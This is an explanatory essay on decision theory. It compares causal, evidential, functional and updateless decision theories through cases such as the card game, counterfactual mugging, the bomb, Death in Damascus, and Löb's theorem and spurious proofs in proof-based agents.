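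Some causalists, including James Joyce, accept that rational plans can change over time in this way. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that CDT can evaluate acts and characters separately, so defecting may be the right act even if it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests that proposals like FDT rest roughly on cooperation with one's past self rather than on decision theory. On either view, "if I took this action" can keep its causal meaning, and the reason to cooperate comes from elsewhere.

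### Choosing a policy

An agent that can suppose a different output for the input it has received can do the same for inputs it has not received. Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show why it might want to. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating his true belief. They play once, in separate rooms, so Bob can't read Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she plays.

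Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. That is the best possible result, so showing the card looks obviously right. But Alice has four policies, and their costs are:

| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show low cards only | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show high cards only | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
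| Always show | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

If Alice always hides her card, Bob learns nothing and says 1/2, which costs her 25 cents. If she shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so drawing a high card costs her a dollar. Before the draw, she would therefore want to commit to hiding every card.

If Alice holds the low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents and gains her nothing in the current game. She would benefit only in a game where she had drawn a high card, and a causal decision theorist would not count that benefit as a consequence of hiding the low one. The benefit does count if Alice is choosing a policy, because the same policy covers both cards and Bob responds to it.

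Under UDT, Alice follows the policy that would have seemed best in advance. As McAllister (2011) describes the procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at any input. It then finds the best mapping, f\*, and returns f\*(X) when it receives input X.

Dai's first version chose only the output for the input received. In the card game, this can leave Alice with a bad policy. Suppose she assumes that she would show a high card. Bob can then infer that a hidden card is low, so her average loss is 50 cents whether she hides low cards or shows them. If she instead assumes that she would show a low card, her average loss is also 50 cents whether she hides high cards or shows them. No single change improves on "always show", but changing both outputs, so that she always hides her card,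 halves the loss. The formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper also sets one output at a time, though they say they prefer a version that compares policies.

Policy selection still takes evidence into account, and it differs from ordinary updating only when something depends on what the agent would do after a different observation. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. A program must state the probability that each ball is red as someone draws it, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The best policy is to state the fraction of remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and then 4/9 if the first ball was red. Ordinary updating gives the same answers.

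Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009, is a case of this kind. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000 if she predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that pays after heads gains 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, so a UDT agent pays, even though it knows that the coin landed heads. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents refuse when asked, but would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

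The same reasoning applies to evidential blackmail, where a researcher sends a message if exactly one of "there is a scandal" and "the agent will pay" is true. Setting the output for the input "message" to "pay" changes how often the message arrives, but not how often there is a scandal. So an FDT agent refuses, as does an updateless EDT agent. A CDT agent refuses too, but the CDT and FDT agents disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent thinks the message and the scandal would both still have happened, which would make a perfect predictor wrong. The FDT agent thinks the message would not have come.

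Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT is limited in practice because the agent has to judge its policies from an earlier standpoint that already includes every situation it could face. A real agent often thinks of possibilities that its earlier self had not considered.

### The bomb

MacAskill uses an extreme case to attack this way of counting consequences. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would choose. If she predicted "right", she put a bomb in the left box, and if she predicted "left", she put nothing there. She made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted "right". You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict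 your actions again.

Under FDT, you should take the left box. If your algorithm returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "left" too, and there would be no bomb. An agent with this policy saves $100 nearly every time and burns once in a trillion trillion times, so the policy is better on average unless you value your life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks any decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what situation you are in and what each option would bring, you should choose the option that brings the most.

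Demski replies to MacAskill that we should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem, including the predictor's error rate. He compares the agent who burns to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and loses. He thinks anyone who complains about the result is only complaining about bad luck. MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities would make you order an avocado sandwich even after finding out that you prefer hummus. Demski answers that, judged by those same earlier probabilities, the policy "order whichever I have found I like" does better than "always order avocado".

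That answers the sandwich case, but the comparison with a gambler is imperfect, because a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back, whereas you can still pay $100 and live. Demski has to say that you should give up this chance because an agent who would pay when facing a bomb nearly always faces one and pays.

Other commenters reply that Guaranteed Payoffs also has unattractive results. In a problem from Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue you only if you are going to pay her $1,000 when you reach the city. By then, paying gains you nothing, so under the principle you should keep the money. If you know that you will follow the principle, you can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves you behind. Many people think that you should pay. MacAskill can reply, as with the twins, that it is good to be someone who pays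 even though paying is irrational. The example shows that his principle is disputed, but it doesn't make choosing to burn to death seem more sensible.

Another commenter asks what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have chosen "left". You do see a bomb, so you must be in the rare case where the predictor was wrong, and UDT also recommends the right box. FDT recommends the left box only if the simulation also saw the bomb and the note. In that case you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you care only about yourself, this uncertainty gives you no further reason to choose to burn. If you are the simulation, you will end once you have chosen, and if you are not, the bomb is real. UDT can't express this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking one person in them as "me".

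### When do two systems compute the same function?

FDT assumes that there is a fact about which systems run the agent's algorithm, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that is like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. For 2 + 2 it shows "−4". It may be adding and then reversing the sign, or a minus sign may mean "positive" in that country, in which case it computes exactly what our calculators do. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to read the symbols.

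One commenter replies that FDT does not need the two outputs to look alike, as long as one is a fixed translation of the other. If an English-speaking agent returns "one box" and its simulation returns "une boîte", the agent can compare the pair "one box, une boîte" with "two boxes, deux boîtes". Similarly, the agent can predict the second calculator's output from the first's under either reading of the minus sign.

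This deals with the minus sign, but MacAskill has a broader worry. On many accounts of computation, a physical process runs a program if some mapping matches its states to the program's, and there are a great many mappings. If part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm under one of these mappings, then supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too. Demski agrees that a good theory must not have this result, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles. He adds that anyone who thinks minds are computations also needs there to be a fact about which computations are running.

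The approach also has trouble with algorithms that only partly resemble the agent's. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent might treat exact copies as fully under its "logical control", with the control falling off sharply as copies become less alike, but they don't know how this would work. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She runs nothing like the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent would take both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most possible predictors are like this, in which case FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate FDT.

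Some commenters accept this result because no choice of output changes the agent's nationality, so leaving the $1,000 gains nothing. Demski, who partly shares the worry, suggests that the agent's reasoning might still be connected to the predictor's evidence. Suppose 10% of Scots reason exactly as the agent does because they read the same fairy tale as children, and the predictor expects each Scot to do what most Scots do. If 55% of Scots take both boxes, including these 10%, setting the output to "one box" lowers the figure to 45%. The prediction changes, and the agent should take one box. If 70% take both boxes, the figure falls only to 60%, the prediction stays the same, and the agent should take both.

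MacAskill also argues that FDT makes implausible jumps. In a series of causes that starts with something like a lesion and gradually becomes more like a predictor, a tiny physical change would at some point switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski and others answer that any rule for picking the best option makes jumps, just as a small change in price can make you choose a different hotel. This answer works if dependence comes in degrees, because the value of each option then changes smoothly until one overtakes the other. But if two systems either compute the same function or do not, the values themselves jump, and MacAskill's objection stands. FDT does not yet specify whether dependence comes in degrees.

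### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. His *On Functional Decision Theory* explains why he finds functional decision theory (FDT) unconvincing, then gives extracts from the report. One of his reasons concerns blackmail. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. FDT tells you to refuse because agents who refuse rarely face blackmail. But "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," Schwarz writes, and he thinks you would be insane not to pay.

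FDT's advice depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she demands $1,000, and carrying out the threat would cost the agent $1,000,000. If the agent would pay, she always makes the threat, and the agent loses $1,000. If the agent would refuse, she makes it only by mistake. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses even after receiving the threat. At any rate above 0.1%, it pays. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT would refuse Schwarz's $1 demand only if the blackmailer made this mistake less than once in a million times. This limits the objection to very accurate blackmailers, but does not remove it. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

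In the referee report, Schwarz objects to how FDT interprets "if I took this action". When an FDT agent evaluates refusing, it supposes that its algorithm returns "refuse" on receiving a threat. In most of the resulting scenarios, no threat arrives and the agent refuses nothing. But "if I refused, I would refuse" is trivially true, so the agent isn't supposing that it refuses. Schwarz therefore recommends that FDT's defenders stop presenting it as an account of what would happen if the agent acted, and say instead that an agent ought to choose by supposing what its algorithm returns. That seems right, but they would then also need to argue that this supposition, rather than one about the act, should guide the act.

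Schwarz also doubts the theory because supposing a different output can involve supposing changes far beyond the agent. In his case Procreation, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that a happy life is worth 100 to you, a miserable one 40 and never existing 0, and that your father's choice matches your output 95% of the time. Under FDT, the expected value of having children is 0.95 × 40 = 38 and that of not having them is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so you have children and are miserable. A CDT agent in your position holds her existence fixed, so she compares 40 for having children with 100 for not having them, remains childless and lives happily.

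Defenders of FDT reply that the comparison is unfair, because the father follows FDT whichever theory the child follows. If he always used the child's theory instead, a child who would decline to have children would probably never have existed. But this changes the case, and in the original the child already exists. The example is hard to dismiss for anyone who thinks a person's existence is settled by the time they choose.

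Schwarz also asks why the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which may be false but isn't contradictory. If she had been that kind of agent, the predictor would have examined someone different and made a different prediction. This works for anyone who has studied or copied the agent. It doesn't obviously work for a twin built independently, like the calculators on opposite sides of the universe, because the twin would have been the same even if the agent had been of a different kind. FDT's impossible supposition also covers that case, which may be the best reason to put up with it.

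The drawback is that there is no generally accepted way to reason from an impossible supposition. Mathematicians who suppose something false in order to refute it accept whatever follows, including contradictions. Schwarz says that if FDT agents did the same, then when they supposed that FDT recommends two boxes, they would conclude that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. Their probabilities would also be incoherent, since they would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts them. It is also unclear how much else should change when an agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer to this problem, including whether FDT's answers to other problems should change. If they do, an agent might choose an action because of the benefits of a different action in a different problem.

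Schwarz thinks a simpler way to build agents that cooperate is to change what they care about. If each twin values the other's payoff as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to it, mutual defection 2, and either mixed result 3. Cooperating is then better by 1 whatever the other twin does, so a CDT agent cooperates. To make agents resist blackmail, Schwarz would give them some pride or vengefulness. This may be good advice for an engineer, but it doesn't answer the original question of what two selfish twins should do.

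### Who draws the graph?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They aren't sure that graphs like Pearl's can represent it. They find it encouraging that people reason easily about unproved mathematical claims and often notice when someone is predicting them. MacAskill replies that FDT is more "a promissory note" than a new decision theory until someone solves the problem.

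Demski answers that CDT also takes its graph as given, and he doubts that the causal graph is always easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself may find it easier to conclude that it controls both players than to discover that they run on separate computers. The comparison has some force, since the smoking lesion showed how much what CDT recommends can depend on the direction of one arrow. But a randomised trial can determine that direction, and nobody has described a comparable test for whether a prediction depends on an algorithm's output or only correlates with it.

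Demski also thinks that other theories only hide the problem. An EDT agent that is a computer program may be able to prove which action it will take, and then it too has to evaluate an action it knows to be impossible. For some simple agents, searching for proofs about what each possible output would imply is at least a definite way to compute what depends on the output.

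## Agents that can predict their own choice

An agent that has read its own source code, or simply knows its own habits, may be able to work out what it will do before it has finished choosing. This knowledge causes trouble for conditioning. Suppose Emmy, with the $5 and the $10 in front of her, is certain that she will take the $10. The probability that she takes the $5 is then zero, and so is the probability that she takes it and ends up with $5. Jeffrey's rule divides one by the other:

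P(she gets $5 | she takes the $5) = P(she gets $5 and takes the $5) / P(she takes the $5) = 0/0.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is a divide-by-zero error. The expected value of taking the $5 is undefined, so Emmy can't compare it with the expected value of taking the $10.

The causal readings still give an answer when the action has probability zero. In the nearest world where Emmy takes the $5, she has $5, however sure she is that she will leave it. An intervention gives the same answer, because it deletes the equation that makes her take the $10. If someone has drawn the graph, an FDT agent can set its output to "five" even if it knows that its algorithm returns "ten". An agent that searches for proofs can do worse than Emmy, because a proof may lead it to take the $5.

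### Adding a little uncertainty

One fix is to keep the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, for instance by making it occasionally act at random. Every action then has a positive probability, so the conditional probabilities of its outcomes are defined. But these probabilities may still mislead the agent, as Soares and Fallenstein show with an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it.

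To put figures on their example, suppose the left path leads to $5 and the right path to $10. The agent will go left unless a cosmic ray damages its processor, which has a one in a million chance. If it goes right, it must be damaged, and it would pay $8 to have itself reset. So V(right) = 10 − 8 = 2 and V(left) = 5, and an EDT agent goes left. A chance of one in a billion would give the same $2, because V(right) is calculated only from the cases where the agent goes right. Under an intervention, the chance of damage stays at one in a million, so going right is worth almost exactly $10.

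Self-knowledge helped the EDT agent in the smoking lesion case, but it doesn't help here. If the agent checks its processor and finds no damage, it becomes certain that it will go left, and the value of going right is 0/0 again. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the underlying problem is conditioning, not the zero probability. Conditioning on going right brings in whatever could have made the agent go right, which has no bearing on where the path leads.

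Another repair is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) traces this idea to the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who thought a person could clearly have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. Emmy could then be certain of taking the $10 and still believe that she gets $5 given that she takes the $5. But this repair doesn't guarantee the right answer, because the usual ratio no longer constrains what she believes about an action of probability zero. She could just as consistently believe that she gets nothing given that she takes the $5.

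### Can a deliberating agent have a forecast?

Perhaps Emmy should not have assigned any probability to taking the $5. Spohn argued in the 1970s that an agent has no probabilities for the options it is choosing between, and Isaac Levi later defended the same view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent who is choosing must regard each option as a serious possibility, from a strong thesis, that the agent must not assign a probability to any option. Levi applies both only to the present choice, so Emmy may still predict what other people will do, or what she will do next year.

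The arguments for the strong thesis treat probabilities as betting rates. If the most someone would pay for a ticket worth $10 in the event of rain is $4, their probability of rain is 4/10. Now offer Emmy a ticket that costs $12 and pays $18 if she takes the $5. She should buy it and take the $5, which leaves her with $5 + $6 = $11 instead of $10. If the ticket costs $4 and pays $6, she should refuse, because buying it and taking the $5 would leave her with only $7. The ratio of price to prize is 2/3 both times, so her willingness to bet depends on the profit and not on the odds. This is roughly Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*

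Levi's argument goes further. Offer Emmy a ticket that pays $100 if she takes the $10.

1. She now has four options, since she can take either bill with or without the ticket.
2. At any price below $100, she does best to buy the ticket and take the $10. At $100 she breaks even on the ticket.
3. Her betting rate for taking the $10 is therefore 100/100 = 1. If probabilities are betting rates, she is certain that she will take it.
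4. By the weak thesis, taking the $5 is then not an option for her.

The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every decision, so the principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that Emmy has such probabilities. He allows that she could consistently have another kind of probability for her options that plays no part in expected values, but he thinks it would be useless. Spohn likewise argued that an agent picks the option it likes best, however probable that option is.

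If Levi is right, Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, because its probabilities can commit the agent to a forecast. Suppose she believes that the opaque box is full for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers, and also that 99% of full boxes and 1% of empty ones go to one-boxers. Let a be her probability of taking one box and b her probability that the box is full. Then

a = 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b)

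b = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a)

and the only solution is a = b = 0.5. Rabinowicz, who gives the general form of these equations, points out that EDT needs only the probabilities of outcomes given actions. An agent with no opinion about which boxes go to one-boxers can use the theory without committing herself to a forecast.

Rabinowicz also objects to the betting argument. Emmy will pay $100 for the ticket if she also takes the $10, but this doesn't show that she would pay $100 for the ticket considered alone. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, and may be willing just to swerve, but won't accelerate if she has any doubt that she will swerve. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls both parts of the package, so she has no such doubt. If she considers the ticket alone, she is predicting her choice and has stopped deliberating.

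Rabinowicz grants that an agent has no betting rates for its present options. He concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates, because the offer of a bet can change the probability it is supposed to measure. He describes an arrangement that would avoid this. Emmy agrees to trade, at a stated price, a ticket that pays a prize if she takes the bill named on it. She has no idea whether she will have to buy or sell the ticket, so the deal gives her no new reason to take either bill. If she judges such deals by their worst case, she will accept only when the price divided by the prize equals her probability of taking the named bill. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance about whether one will buy or sell is very rare.

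He also asks why a forecast should vanish when deliberation begins. If Emmy had good evidence on Monday that she would take the $10 on Tuesday, she still has that evidence when she sees the bills. The forecast may even save her from thinking hard about an unattractive option she will almost certainly reject.

James Joyce goes further in a reply to Levi that Liu and Price quote. He thinks agents need beliefs about their own decisions to see their acts as under their control. He agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but thinks agents can avoid it by keeping an action's probability out of the calculation of its expected utility. On his account, beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. Emmy makes up her mind by becoming sure that she has decided on the $10, which makes that belief true. She may therefore ignore evidence from her past behaviour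 while she deliberates.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that the strong thesis leaves gaps in an agent's probabilities, and that these gaps lead to others. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, discuss Hájek's example of a man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, whose wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. Other people can have a probability for her worrying, even though he has evidence about his intentions that they lack.

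Liu and Price compare an agent who is still deliberating to Miss Marple, who was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it and is now considering new evidence. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, and she doesn't have a new figure yet. They think much of the dispute over whether agents can predict their own choice is about words, since Joyce counts a forming intention as a kind of belief and Ramsey did not. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting an act and deciding on it with a case in which neuroscientists control your thoughts through a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You predict the walk because you believe them, whereas a decision to walk would rest on your reasons for walking.

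Spohn and Levi need probabilities to be betting rates in order to rule out an agent's forecasts of its own choice. Levi also needs the premise that an option the agent is sure to reject is not an option. Their opponents need another account of probability and a use for these forecasts. The important point for decision theory is that a program with access to its own code has evidence about what it will do, whatever we call the resulting state of mind. That evidence can also bear on the rest of the world if someone else has predicted the choice.

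*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a weaker claim, that a free agent can't always be predicted, even if it doesn't choose at random and the predictor has full information about it. For example, nobody can show a correct forecast to an agent that always does the opposite of the forecast it sees. A CDT agent can have much the same problem when it forecasts its own choice.

### Death in Damascus

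In a case from Gibbard and Harper, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or go to Aleppo. Death predicted yesterday where she would be, he is never wrong, and he must now go to the city he predicted. She dies if they are in the same city and survives otherwise. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let q be her probability of going to Aleppo. Since Death's prediction is perfect, q is also her probability that he will be there. Her choice doesn't cause his, so under CDT she uses the same q to evaluate both cities:

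U(Aleppo) = 1 − q

U(Damascus) = q

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | stay in Damascus |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | go to Aleppo |

An agent who is 90% sure that she will go to Aleppo should stay, but once she becomes 90% sure that she will stay, she should go. Neither choice is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense. Joyce's safeguard doesn't prevent this, because her forecast still affects the result through the probability that Death is in Aleppo, even though the formula never weights going there by how likely she is to go. Philosophers call this decision dependence, and Fusco uses it in her defence of CDT against Elga.

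Under EDT both cities are worth 0, because Death will be wherever she goes. FDT gives the same values, since setting the output of her algorithm also changes Death's prediction. These values don't change with her forecast, though EDT still can't evaluate a city she is certain to avoid.

### Deliberating until the forecast settles

Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius handle such cases with Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the agent becomes more inclined to choose whichever option currently scores higher. If Damascus scores 0.9 and Aleppo 0.1, she becomes more confident that she will stay. This changes her probability for where Death is, so she recalculates the scores, and she repeats the process until her probabilities stop changing.

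Suppose that in each round she adds to q a quarter of the difference U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus). From 0.9, q falls to 0.7, then 0.6, 0.55 and 0.525, and it approaches 0.5. At 0.5 the two cities are equally good and q stops changing, so her deliberation is in equilibrium. If she added the whole difference each time, q would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. The method therefore works only if she adds a small enough fraction of the difference in each round.

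Her forecast is now stable, but she is indifferent between the cities. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce permits her to choose either, while Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what she should believe about her choice. Levinstein and Soares assume that she chooses by tossing a mental coin whose bias matches her forecast, because the forecast would be poorly calibrated if she predictably acted otherwise. Death can also predict how the coin lands, so she dies in either city.

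They then add a $1 cost for going to Aleppo, where the agent values her life at $1,000. If p is her probability of staying, staying is worth 1,000(1 − p) and going is worth 1,000p − 1. These are equal when p = 0.5005, so she goes to Aleppo almost half the time. Yet she knows that she will die wherever she goes, so it seems clear that she should stay and keep the dollar. The result is stranger if going costs $500, because p then settles at 0.75 and a quarter of the time she pays half the value of her life to die in Aleppo.

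The objection has less force when the agent's choice is only weak evidence about the state. In Murder Lesion, a case Joyce discusses, an agent must decide whether to shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −30, and not shooting 0. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the others, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

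Before a CDT agent considers her own inclinations, she values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she is inclined to shoot. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. The value of shooting falls to −16.7 if she becomes sure that she will shoot and rises to 7.9 if she becomes sure that she won't. Her forecast settles at about a 32% chance of shooting. At that point she is 25% sure that she has the lesion, and both options are worth 0. An EDT agent doesn't shoot, because people who shoot get −16.7 on average. A causalist can answer, as in the smoking lesion case, that refusing to shoot doesn't change whether she has the lesion.

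A case from Ahmed is harder for causalists. Going to Aleppo is free again, but the agent can pay $1 for a random coin to choose her city. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land, so buying it gives her a 50% chance of survival. Without it she is certain to die. Yet under CDT, one of the cities always scores at least $500, wherever she thinks Death is, while buying the coin scores $499. A CDT agent therefore refuses the coin. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causalists would do this, though they allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it.

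They have a further case that applies to every standard version. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus, where dying is worth $500 on balance because she would get to talk to the gods. The payoffs are:

| Agent goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus is worse than either city wherever Death is, so a CDT agent never climbs it, whatever she predicts she will do. She gets 0, while an EDT or FDT agent climbs and gets 500. Newcomb's problem has the same structure: taking one box is worse whatever the predictor did, but one-boxers usually end up richer. A causalist who accepts two-boxing can therefore refuse to climb for the same reason. That defence doesn't apply to paying $1 to go to Aleppo. A two-boxer would have had less if she had taken one box,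 whatever the predictor did. But an agent who meets Death in Aleppo would, by her own causal reasoning, have survived in Damascus and kept the dollar.

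## Deriving consequences by proof

Functional decision theory needs someone to supply a graph of everything that depends on the agent's algorithm. A program with access to its own code and the code of the world around it could instead try to derive those consequences by logic. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov worked out a version of this idea in 2011 to make Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) precise.

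Let A() be the agent's program, which returns an action. Let U() be a program for the whole world, which runs A() somewhere inside it and returns the agent's utility. Claims about what programs return can be translated into claims about whole numbers, so the agent can look for proofs of them in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form

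A() = a → U() = u,

where the arrow is the material conditional. Soares and Fallenstein call the resulting method proof-based UDT:

```
for each outcome u, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
            return a
return the first action on the list
```

A() can mention its own code through quining, a standard trick that lets a program contain a description of itself. The third line is harder to carry out because a search for a proof never ends if the sentence has none. Soares and Fallenstein therefore give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a search will ever end. They intend the method as a definition of the best choice, not as software.

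The method's main advantage is that nobody has to find the agent's copies in advance. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply it to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where the possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent first looks for a proof that some action yields 3, but finds none because the twins always act alike. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, since if A() returns "cooperate", both twins cooperate. Even if the twin's program is written in another programming language, a proof about U() will take the twin into account as long as PA can prove that the two programs give the same answer. The proof plays the role that subjunctive dependence plays in FDT, but it doesn't require a graph.

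With the same search, the agent resists some kinds of blackmail. Suppose a researcher has a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and releases it only after predicting from the agent's code that the agent will pay. A researcher who predicts a refusal doesn't release the virus, so PA proves that refusing leads to the best outcome, which is losing nothing. Paying doesn't lead to that outcome, so the agent refuses.

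### Löb's theorem

A material conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if PA can prove that the agent will not defect, it can also prove that defecting yields 3, or 0, or anything else. The method therefore depends on what the agent can prove about its own choice, and the logician Martin Löb's 1955 theorem makes some surprising proofs of this kind possible.

Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem says that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P itself. In symbols,

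□(□P → P) → □P.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproven at the time. If Peano arithmetic (PA) could prove the statement "if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", then by Löb's theorem PA could prove the hypothesis itself, even if it were false. So PA can't prove in general that everything it proves is true. It can prove "if PA proves P, then P is true" for a particular sentence P only if it can also prove P.

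Löb's theorem matters for agents because a proof about an agent can affect what the agent does. Critch describes a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent whose code it can read. FairBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, although it looks as if both searches will run out because each program's choice depends on the other's. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first. A proof that the FairBots cooperate would lead each of them to cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Critch proves a version of the theorem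 for proofs of limited length, so the result applies to programs that could be run.

### How an agent proves its way to the $5

In FairBot's case, the self-fulfilling proof is good for everyone. Demski and Garrabrant show how one can also make an agent take the wrong bill. In their version of the choice between $5 and $10, the world pays whatever the agent takes:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
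    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    search for proofs of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y equal to 0, 5 or 10
    if some proof has x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

This looks safe, since the agent takes the $10 unless it proves that the $5 is better. But let P be the sentence

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

PA can reason as follows.

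1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof with x > y, so by its code A() = 5.
3. By the world's code, U() = 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since A() = 5, "A() = 10" is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

(Step 2 assumes that the agent finds a proof if there is one. This holds if it has an oracle. Demski and Garrabrant's agent searches for a limited time, and it takes the $5 if the limit is high enough.)

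Every step is valid, and P is true. PA also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10", which follows from the world's code alone. The two conditionals about the $10 don't contradict each other, because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof. It validly proves that an action has a bad result, but this holds only because the agent doesn't take the action.

### Why the mistake lasts

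Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because a longer search only makes it more likely to find the proof. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent takes the $5, receives $5 as P implies, and never sees what would have happened if it had taken the $10.

The agent's failure might be due to its code, which treats the two bills differently. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what both actions lead to, then takes the action with the better outcome according to that proof. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof needs only two lines of U().

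That protection disappears when the world is harder to calculate. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, imagines adding a long computation to the branch of U() that pays $10. A genuine proof that the $10 is better has to work through the computation. A spurious proof for the $5 can ignore it because that branch never runs, so the proof stays about as short as before. If the long branch paid nothing, the agent might choose correctly because of a spurious proof, and an observer would notice nothing wrong.

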